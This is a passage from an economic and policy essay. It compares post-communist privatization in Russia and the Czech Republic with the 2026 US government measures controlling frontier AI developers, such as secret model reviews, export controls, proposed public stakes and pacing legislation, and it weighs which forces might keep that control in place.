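| Up to 40% for managers who promised to avoid bankruptcy | 1.3% |

The 51% package was very cheap because its price was based on 1992 book values, which were far too low after inflation. The reformers offered it because lobbies for managers and workers controlled parliament and could have blocked the whole programme.

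By mid-1994 Russia had turned more than 20,000 medium and large state enterprises into joint-stock companies and offered shares in 16,500 of them at voucher auctions, according to *Residual Divestiture Following Mass Privatization*. In a later book, also called *Privatizing Russia*, Boycko and colleagues report that two thirds of Russian industry was then privately owned and 40 million Russians owned shares.

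The Czech scheme was smaller, with nearly 1,700 firms in two waves, and it set aside no majority for insiders. Citizens paid about $35 for a book of voucher points, a fee meant to put off people who weren't interested, and bid for shares over several rounds. Most didn't want to choose between hundreds of unfamiliar companies, so about two thirds of the points went to investment funds. Czechs therefore mostly got a claim on a fund that somebody else managed, rather than shares in their own workplace as Russians mostly did.

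### How insiders ended up in charge

In two small surveys from 1993, covering 55 Russian firms in total, managers and workers owned most of the shares after the first sales. In one survey, they held 70% on average, outside investors 14% and the state 16%. In the other, they held 61%, and outsiders and the state held about 19% each.

Managers in the first survey held only about 17% of the shares, but that understates their power. They bought extra shares from workers and at the auctions, sometimes with loans from the company. The managers of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow tried to keep other bidders away by disguising the hotel's name. Some managers persuaded workers to sign over their votes through formal trusts. When outsiders tried to take over a firm, its workers often sided with the managers, who seem to have limited layoffs in return.

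Funds that collected vouchers from the public could have restrained the managers, but few succeeded. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, surveyed 148 Russian funds with shares in about 5,000 firms and found the funds had little influence because insiders already dominated the firms.

In the Czech Republic the funds did get control, but banks had founded the largest ones, and the state still held large stakes in the banks. The government had therefore kept a good deal of power over firms it had just given away, if votes are traced by Bortolotti and Faccio's method. The banks also had a reason to keep lending to weak firms that their funds partly owned, which preserved a soft budget constraint.

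Whoever controlled a firm could then strip it through related companies, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. Suppose a manager owns a fraction α of a firm and all of a separate trading company. He has the firm sell the trading company goods worth 100 for 80. The trading company gains 20 and the firm loses 20, of which he bears only his own fraction. If D is the amount diverted, his net gain is

(1 − α)D.

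If someone who controls a firm steals 20 from it, he gains 19 if he owns 5% of the firm, 12 if he owns 40%, and nothing if he owns all of it, because his own stake loses value. Theft therefore pays best for people who have control rights but few cash-flow rights, as many Russian managers and nearly all Czech fund managers did.

Share prices suggest that investors expected this. American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee on the stock market, and Russian ones about $100. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a large piece of Moscow, was worth about $16 million. Russian wages were a tenth of Western ones, so Boycko and colleagues reckoned that Russian firms should have been worth roughly a tenth as much per worker, or $10,000. They concluded that workers, managers and the government would take about 99% of what belonged to shareholders. That figure is whatever the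 wage gap doesn't explain, so it also includes anything else that made Russian shares unattractive. But a discount that large is hard to explain unless investors expected a great deal of theft.

### Loans for shares

Russia's voucher auctions left the state with large holdings in oil and metals. By September 1995 the government had raised about $36 million from privatization that year, against a budget target of $1.9 billion, and parliament had banned further sales of oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin proposed a way round the ban (Treisman 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*). Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in 12 large companies as security. If the government did not repay them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The loans came to about $800 million. The government never repaid the loans, and most of the lenders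 sold the shares to themselves.

The first auction took place on 3 November 1995 in Surgut, a Siberian oil town, for the right to make a loan secured on 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz. The local airport closed that day. Two bidders got into the room, and officials excluded a third over its paperwork. Surgutneftegaz's own pension fund won and lent $88.3 million against shares with a market value of $288.3 million.

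The terms also required the winner to pay off $227 million of the company's tax arrears within ten days. An outsider would therefore have needed about $315 million in cash. Clearing the debt would have raised the value of the 40% stake by about $91 million, to $379 million, so the outsider would have gained only $64 million. The condition cost the insiders much less than it would have cost an outsider, because the company owed the tax anyway.

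| Company | Winner | Stake | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | $230.2m | $263.6m | 13% |
| Sibneft | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $107.3m | $128.1m | 16% |
| Yukos | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $159.8m | $290.5m | 45% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its own management | 40% | $88.3m | $288.3m | 69% |
| LUKoil | Its own management | 5% | $41.0m | $383.0m | 89% |

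Alfred Kokh, who ran the state property committee, told critics that his aim was to raise money and that "I don't think competition is an end in itself" (The Moscow Times' *Auction Chief Cash Before Competition*). Inkombank, a bank that lost its chance at Sibneft, said that everything had been decided beforehand, and independent observers agreed (The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note*).

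Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks their reputation is otherwise exaggerated. The 12 stakes made up 8 to 10% of a tiny stock market. Governments in other countries have sold shares at average discounts of about 34%, so Potanin and Berezovsky did not do unusually well. Soviet-era managers got the largest discounts, about $542 million at two companies, compared with $185 million for the three financiers. The buyers also took a risk, because the Communists looked likely to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. Berezovsky looked for Western partners and found none.

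Comparing what the buyers paid with the market price probably understates how much they gained, though. The market price was what outside shareholders would pay, knowing that insiders would take most of the profits. The shares were worth more to a buyer who gained control, because he could stop the old managers from stealing the profits or take them himself. The organisers also chose who could apply, whereas the usual discount in a public offering is open to anyone.

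The government could have got out of the arrangement by repaying the loans. Boris Yeltsin won the election in July 1996, and by August and September the five stakes in the table had a market value of nearly $2 billion. Repaying the loans on them would have cost about $553 million. But the government was short of cash and did not repay them. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin's heart trouble also left his ministers unwilling to start a fight with the tycoons. One of those tycoons, Potanin, joined the government.

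### Was speed the mistake?

Some of the sharpest criticism of fast privatization came from self-described former supporters Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000). In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, they argue that it is likely to produce massive self-dealing unless a country already has the means to control self-dealing, and that a country just leaving central planning will not have them. In the arithmetic above, a court that punished diversion would reduce the manager's net gain from taking D, whatever the manager's stake.

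In *Whither Reform* (2000), the economist Joseph Stiglitz blamed Russia's failures on a misunderstanding of the foundations of a market economy. He and his World Bank colleague David Ellerman also objected to long "agency chains", in which a citizen relies on a fund, the fund on a board and the board on a manager, and any of these agents may cheat.

Three Polish economists, Marek Dabrowski, Stanislaw Gomulka and Jacek Rostowski, replied in *Whence reform* that Stiglitz had misdescribed Russia and ignored the successes of Central Europe and the Baltic states. But they shared his low opinion of vouchers, as Stiglitz and Ellerman (2000) pointed out in *Not Poles Apart*. By 2000, the two sides disagreed less about whether voucher schemes had worked well than about whether Russia had a better option.

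Defenders of fast privatisation can fairly argue that a slower Russian programme might have protected little. Treisman says the worst asset-stripping scandals involved companies in which the state kept large stakes. At the gas monopoly Gazprom, 10% of the shares went to the company itself, which later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by its executives' relatives and associates. Courts and regulators would have taken years to build, and managers were already taking assets for themselves.

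This is a good answer to the claim that Russia should have waited, but a weaker defence of the way it sold. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, trace the failures to sales that drew the boundaries between firms badly and allocated shares to insiders. The government could in principle have sold just as fast while giving managers a smaller share, as the Czechs did, although the Russian parliament would probably have refused.

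In the Czech Republic, keeping insiders' shares small was not enough either. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (1999) describes fund managers who enriched themselves at small shareholders' expense, some of them illegally, because hardly anyone supervised the capital markets. The article attributes this to the voucher method itself, which prioritised speed, postponed the legal framework and scattered shares among people with no experience of ownership.

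### The winners of the first round

Hellman (1998) found in *Winners Take All* that the most serious obstruction to reform in the former communist countries came from people who had already done well from it. Managers who had acquired their firms were stripping the assets, bankers were profiting from distorted financial markets, and local officials were keeping new competitors out. These groups did not want communism back, but they wanted reform to go no further. Most economists had expected the obstruction to come from those who lost out, such as pensioners and the unemployed, who would vote reform down before the benefits arrived. Hellman's finding is also close to the opposite of what Boycko and colleagues expected, which was that privatization would create a constituency for further reform because new owners would resent taxes and interference.

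A law to protect small shareholders shows why. Before privatization, a manager has no strong view on such a law. Once he controls a firm and owns 20% of it, the law would cost him 80 for every 100 he could otherwise divert. It would hurt a few managers a lot and help millions of small shareholders a little, so Olson's theory predicts that the managers will win.

Hellman's figures show that output fell most in countries that reformed only partway. By 1994 it averaged 83% of its 1989 level in the countries that had liberalised most, 72% in those that had liberalised least, and 65% and 57% in the two groups between them. Governments that faced frequent elections also reformed more. Voters removed reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but almost all the reforms survived.

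Hellman does not claim that elections caused the reforms. His index also combines privatization with the freeing of prices and trade, so it cannot show whether selling firms quickly made the difference. Still, the Russian reformers' paper contains early evidence for his view. In 1993 they complained that the managers' lobby had supervised the writing of the bankruptcy law, so that failing firms could stay under the same management indefinitely.

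### Which owners ran the firms better?

Poland and Hungary freed prices and opened their markets early but sold large firms more slowly. Hungary's first elected government chose a gradual strategy and relied heavily on sales to foreign companies. In Poland many state firms began to restructure before anyone bought them, because they faced competition and stricter banks.

The best evidence on firms' performance compares types of owner rather than speeds of sale. *Effects of privatization and ownership in transition economies*, a review by Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues, found that firms improved rapidly under foreign owners. Gains under domestic owners were smaller and varied with a region's policies and institutions. The journal version, Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues (2009), adds that the effect of privatization in Central Europe was mostly positive and grew over time.

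*When Does Privatization Work*, a study of Central European firms, finds that outside owners improved performance and insiders (here only managers and workers) did not. It corrects for several kinds of selection, since foreign buyers may have picked the most promising firms. The gains came from higher revenue, with no comparable cut in costs. *Origin and Concentration* (Hanousek, Kočenda and Švejnar, 2005) finds that after the Czech voucher scheme, many kinds of private owner did no better than the state.

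Russian oil fits the same pattern. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62% at the companies that financiers had won through loans for shares, by 46% at the two that their Soviet-era managers had won, and by 15% at three state-owned companies. The financiers had political connections but came from outside the industry. Their companies had the lowest productivity in 1996, so some of their growth may have been recovery from that low level.

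The financiers' behaviour changed as their stakes grew. At first they diluted other shareholders, using both fair and unfair methods. Once they owned most of the shares, they hired foreign engineers, published proper accounts and invested. Berezovsky had influence at the state airline Aeroflot but did not own it, and its assets shrank. This pattern matches the formula for diversion and suggests that concentrated ownership can partly make up for weak courts, though small shareholders lost out in the transition. American manufacturers who bought the war plants they had been operating were also insiders, but they paid the government in cash for whole plants and had no small shareholders to exploit.

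### Russia takes the oil back

In October 2003 Russian police arrested Khodorkovsky, and the tax authorities billed Yukos for more than it could pay. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production business to an unknown bidder, and Rosneft, a state oil company, bought that bidder within days. Gazprom paid about $13 billion for most of Sibneft in 2005, and Rosneft bought another large private producer, TNK-BP, in 2013. The state also took over the carmaker AvtoVAZ and the titanium producer VSMPO-Avisma.

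Before the attack on Yukos, Khodorkovsky had financed opposition parties, while LUKoil's managers kept out of the Kremlin's way and their company stayed private. Rising oil prices had also made the companies far more valuable to whoever controlled them. Poor performance cannot explain the attack, because Yukos invested more in oil production than any other Russian company in the first ten months of 2003. An unfair purchase price does not explain it well either, because LUKoil's managers had received a much larger discount.

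The auctions did make the owners easier to attack. Few Russians would defend a fortune they thought was stolen, and hasty sales left flaws in the paperwork. In 2024 a court returned a ferroalloy producer in Chelyabinsk to the state after prosecutors argued that regional officials had lacked the authority to privatize it in the early 1990s.

The Indian and Japanese cases suggested that a sale becomes hard to reverse once private owners have control, because the state would have to buy them out. The Russian state did buy out Sibneft's owners, but it took Yukos by using tax bills instead of money. Countries that sold slowly have also taken back control. In 2011 Hungary bought 21% of its oil company MOL for €1.9 billion from Surgutneftegaz, whose pension fund had won that first auction in Siberia. In 2017 state-controlled Polish institutions bought a third of the bank Pekao from its Italian owner.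 Hungary and the Polish institutions paid at least the market price.

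## What control do governments now hold over frontier AI developers?

In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic, one of the country's three leading frontier AI developers, withdraw its two most advanced models, although it held no stake in the company. The government has not taken over any AI company the way Russia took over Yukos, but politicians and company heads have since proposed giving it more control, through public shareholdings or a legal power to stop training.

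| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it gives the government |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework for new models | In force but unpublished | Early access, and a say in who else gets it |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Imposed 12 June, lifted 30 June | A veto over who may use a model |
| Limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Ended in July | Delay, at the government's request |
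| "Supply chain risk" label on Anthropic | Still in the courts in August | Power to keep defence contractors away |
| 5% stakes in AI companies | Proposed | A share of profits and a small vote |
| 50% tax payable in stock | Proposed | Possibly a very large vote |
| Law to pace AI development | Proposed | Power to block training or release |

### A voluntary framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was extraordinarily good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government and private computer systems, but one section sets up a process for new AI models:

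1. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the first outside users get the model, so the public may wait much longer. By its own terms, the same section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

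Officials finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Several officials share the review, so no single office is responsible for the result. Officials had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

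### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer the same day, including Americans, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

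On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back online by 1 July. Bove called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The legal basis was weak. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department's export bureau has said potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category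 for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). A single department could therefore take a leading company's main products off the market by letter. Anthropic might have won in court, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the restriction lasted.

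### OpenAI asks first

OpenAI planned a broad launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but the government asked for a limited one after previewing them. On 26 June, OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". In July, the administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch.

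Anthropic and OpenAI previously chose their own early users. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration now decides which companies get the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC. A White House official replied that it does not approve private companies' releases. That is hard to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6, because if a company waits for the government's permission and launches when it comes, the permission is an approval.

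### The dispute with the Department of War

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) unlimited use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts. OpenAI had seen the government act against Anthropic a day before it signed its own contract for classified work.

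An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but the Pentagon also tried to stop other customers from buying from Anthropic. That did not give it the right to rewrite Anthropic's rules, so it falls short of control in the strict sense, but it made keeping those rules much more expensive. The case also suggests that a company can depend on the state through its private customers as well as its state contracts. A company with plenty of private customers can afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but it can less easily afford to lose every customer that sells to the Pentagon.

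### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his full argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes there that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public does. He imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats.

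Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order was in practice an involuntary preapproval regime.

The order's own denial covers only one section of the order, so the Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models under export law without violating it. Conner calls this a stark contradiction. Legally, it probably isn't one, though developers who took the denial as a promise had good reason to feel misled.

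A better objection is that the government may lack the legal power. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that mandatory licensing would require a statute and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. If so, the system works only while companies choose not to sue. They have good reasons not to, since each will soon have another model to release and many want federal contracts.

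"Licensing" may be too generous a term, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, called the letter to Anthropic "standardless" and said it was based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. By the OECD's test, a secret process and a letter to one named company look much more like control than regulation.

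The government can delay a model and influence who uses it first, but it does not choose the developers' managers, set their budgets or tell them what to research. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another president might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, review by judges and perhaps a congressional override. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, are early attempts at such a law.

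### Shares for the public

None of these measures gives the government a share of the profits. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the public should have a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he argued that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then suggested that each leading AI company should give 5% of its shares to an American sovereign fund, a state investment fund. The Financial Times first reported the idea, and Moon (2026) summarised its story on 2 July in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At OpenAI's March valuation of about $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company,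 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposes a 50% tax that AI companies would pay in stock. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) notes that he and Trump rarely agree. Both of their ideas involve public stakes in companies, but the effects would be quite different. Other shareholders can usually outvote a holder of 5% on everything. If the Sanders tax left the public with half of each company's voting shares, the government could block any shareholder decision and, with the support of one small shareholder, choose the board.

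The model for such deals is the US government's stake in Intel. The government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each in exchange for $5.7 billion in grants that it had already awarded under a 2022 law to support chipmaking, plus $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the armed forces. It put in no new money, and Intel had expected to get these funds without giving up any shares.

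In other deals since 2025, the government has become more involved in a company's business. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals, and became its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and arranged to buy magnets from a new factory. MP Materials therefore depends on the government as both an investor and a customer.

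Frontier AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, but they need the government's goodwill. Reports of OpenAI's offer appeared six days after it limited GPT-5.6 and six days before it got the go-ahead. The timing is no evidence of a trade, since Trump had talked about stakes before the restriction. But because the review rules are secret, outsiders have no good way to rule one out.

The logic of Perotti's model of gradual privatization suggests that owning 5% of an AI company would do very little to restrain officials from blocking its models. If a month's delay cut the company's value by $1 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $50 million, while one with half would lose $500 million. A larger stake would restrain officials more, including when a model really was dangerous.

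### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to give the government more power over his company. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the deployment of models that carry a significant risk of catastrophe, but also warned against overly broad powers.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace the whole frontier. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. The plan would let the government block training as well as releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That is a large step beyond the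 June proposal, because the power to block training would give the government a veto over what a company makes next, in addition to control over finished products.

The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. If each generation takes 120 days and depends entirely on the last, the company produces about three generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and reduce output to fewer than two a year. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. On the same assumptions, that wait would allow about 2.7 generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

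*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that Amodei's call for regulation had found little support outside Anthropic. A day later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Both reports can be true, because a company can want limits other than those Amodei proposes. OpenAI's leaders, for example, want developers to prove that their safety measures work before building smarter systems.

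Congress has passed none of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can still veto a bill.

### Gradual control, public ownership or neither

Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in 2024 that the US government would not nationalize AI companies outright. It expected a "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually add powers as their security worries grow, while the companies stay privately owned. The events of 2026 have fit this prediction well so far. The order, the export letter and the request to OpenAI all came within a month, and none required the government to buy anything.

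The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue for public ownership of AI companies if the market fails them. Such a rescue would resemble those of 2008 and settle who gets the profits if the companies recover. But it would do nothing about risky models at a company that investors are happy to fund, the situation that worries Amodei.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI chief, opposes both approaches. In June he warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for staying ahead of China (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). He dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an established company shapes the rules to suit itself. In November 2025 he ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one big developer failed, others would take its place.

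The charge of regulatory capture should be taken seriously, because Anthropic can afford audits that a small rival could not. The charge is weaker against the speed limit, which would first restrict the companies with the strongest models. The argument against a bailout is sound if one developer fails, but it would be of little use if investors abandoned all the developers at once, as they nearly did with banks in 2008.

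### How China does it

China's government has a more complete veto. Companies must register AI services before offering them to the public. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials have turned this registration into licensing. They decide which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. The state also holds golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop large AI models.

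The institute fears that Washington could drift the same way. A government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, at first for safety and later over speech. The United States and China still differ widely. American officials have restricted models over security, whereas China's rules routinely cover political content. American companies can also sue their government, as Anthropic has, with a realistic chance of winning. But China publishes its registration rules, while American developers outside the White House meetings cannot read the framework that may later apply to them.

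## Which forces would keep or end state control of AI developers?

The American government's control of frontier AI developers is about six months old. It consists mainly of a secret review of models before release and a legally doubtful power to cut off a model's foreign users by letter. Six months is too short to show lock-in, so any judgement about what would make control last must rely on older cases.

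### Who would defend it?

State control gains supporters once people's jobs or incomes depend on it. Inside government, the most likely supporters are the staff who test models at the National Security Agency and at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside government, they are contractors with security clearances and the "trusted partners" who get new models before their competitors do. These groups are still small, and many testers could probably earn more at the companies whose models they test. In that respect the testers resemble the executives on leave at the War Production Board, who had good jobs to return to in 1945.

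A public dividend would give far more people a stake in state ownership. Senator Sanders's bill could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. Voters would notice if a later government tried to sell the shares that paid them that much. The closest precedent is the subsidy for Japan's post offices, which comes partly from dividends on the state's shares.

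But a dividend comes from the state's cash-flow rights. People who rely on the cheque would want the state to keep its shares, but would have little reason to defend its power to block a model, since blocking models cuts the profits that pay them. A tax could also fund the cheque without the state owning any shares. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a dividend funded by taxing AI companies and data centres was the most popular of seven policy ideas put to adults, at 39.9%.

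Some of the controlled companies are asking for more government involvement, unlike the big manufacturers of 1945. Anthropic wants a law that could stop its own training runs, and OpenAI has offered the government shares. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the developers want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. They may also be sincerely afraid of what they are building. A government that wanted to give up control could not count on the whole industry's support.

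Constituencies are a weak force today. They would become a strong one if the cheques started, though mainly as a defence of state ownership.

### Machines and skills that age quickly

Sunk capability would keep state control in place if the government built something useful to itself but nearly worthless to a buyer, like the reactors at Oak Ridge. The obvious candidates, secure computing centres and teams of evaluators, don't fit this description very well, because AI chips have many possible buyers and every developer wants people with evaluators' skills.

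Computing clusters also become outdated quickly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts the growth in computing used to train the largest models at four to five times a year. If that growth continues and training takes as long as before, a government cluster that can just train a leading model when it is built will have only a sixteenth to a twenty-fifth of the necessary power two years later. The government would have to keep buying, and each purchase would give Congress another chance to stop the funding.

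State control can continue after the hardware becomes obsolete. The computers at Oak Ridge became obsolete many times, and the government replaced them and kept the laboratory. A site's power supply, guards and security-cleared staff outlast its chips. Testing AI models also costs less than training them, so a government can keep its evaluators up to date without building the largest cluster in the country.

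The state borrows some of its skill from the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with operations against Chinese networks. If such work led to models trained on classified data, nobody could sell them, and sunk capability would matter much more. Grogan expects a permanent split between commercial AI and classified models of this kind. So far, sunk capability looks like a weak to moderate force.

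### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Secrecy protects state control only if it hides what voters, legislators or judges would need to know to end that control. The evidence for this force is better than for the others. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the text of the review framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

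The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October officials told the group that they had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Officials cited legal exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

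In the closest historical case, the "restricted data" rule of 1946, Congress published the law but kept the technology secret. The secrecy in 2026 is nearly the opposite, because anyone can use and test a released model but the rules for releasing it are secret. Outsiders can therefore see that a model arrived late but not whether the delay prevented any harm. They also couldn't judge the June order against Anthropic, because the government gave no specifics about the security flaw it said it had found.

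Secrecy is probably the strongest force now keeping state control in place, and the easiest to remove. A judge could order the release of the seven withheld pages, or a new president could publish them. Secrecy about reactors gave way within a decade once Congress wanted a private nuclear industry, and a private AI industry already exists.

### What the polls measure

Expectations would keep state control in place if people came to see it as normal and ending it as risky. Most Americans want somebody to restrain AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) put support for more regulation at 66% in October, up six points since December 2025. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority.

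Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey in which 81% of adults would let the government block a risky AI system. In a dispute over safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 15% would give it to the company. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% of voters were more worried about big technology companies and 47% about big government. In 2019, 58% were more worried about big government and 35% about big technology companies.

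These figures show demand for control, and much of that demand existed before the government acted. They don't show whether experiencing control changes people's minds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of that. It surveyed largely the same people in February–March and again in June–July, before and after both the executive order and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

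| Answer | Feb–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is too little government regulation of AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Views on regulation barely moved, despite an unusually dramatic few months. The survey could detect changes in opinion, since it recorded a jump in opposition to data centres. But its second wave began only days after the withdrawal order, too soon to show whether people would get used to it.

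Poll results also depend heavily on wording. Verasight found that 69% favoured making AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund "owned by the American public". But in Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025), only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take a significant stake in a private company. People also don't necessarily want the White House in charge. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts most to regulate AI, and 74% of voters in a poll covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) preferred a bipartisan agency.

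Public expectations are a strong reason to think state control of AI developers will grow, but there is little sign yet that they would make that control hard to end. Wartime price controls had more public support in October 1945 than control of AI developers has now, and a majority had turned against them within a year.

### Training costs and the lure of dividends

Budget strain can end control only if control costs the government money, and a veto costs almost nothing. A state that trained its own model would spend far more. Grogan cites a 2024 forecast by Amodei that a single training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025–26. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that the largest run possible by 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. Congress abandoned the half-built Superconducting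 Super Collider after spending $2 billion, so a state AI project would be vulnerable to cancellation at least until it had produced something useful.

The state might have a reason to keep its shares, because they could bring in money. The Sanders bill would also make the companies bear the losses if their valuations fell, as HCAMag notes, which would remove a good reason to sell. The income is much less certain. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year to pay out 5% of its value, whatever the share price. After ten years it would have about 60% of its original holding, so a half share of each company would have shrunk to about 30%. This is an inference from the size of the payout, and the final terms of a law could prevent such sales. But voters' demand for the cheques might lead the state to sell its controlling stake.

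Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the closest case of a government keeping a valuable claim. But studies of privatization suggest that debt leads governments to sell shares, not to give up control. Budget strain therefore looks like a serious threat to a state-run project but almost no threat to control through a licence.

### Waste needs a yardstick

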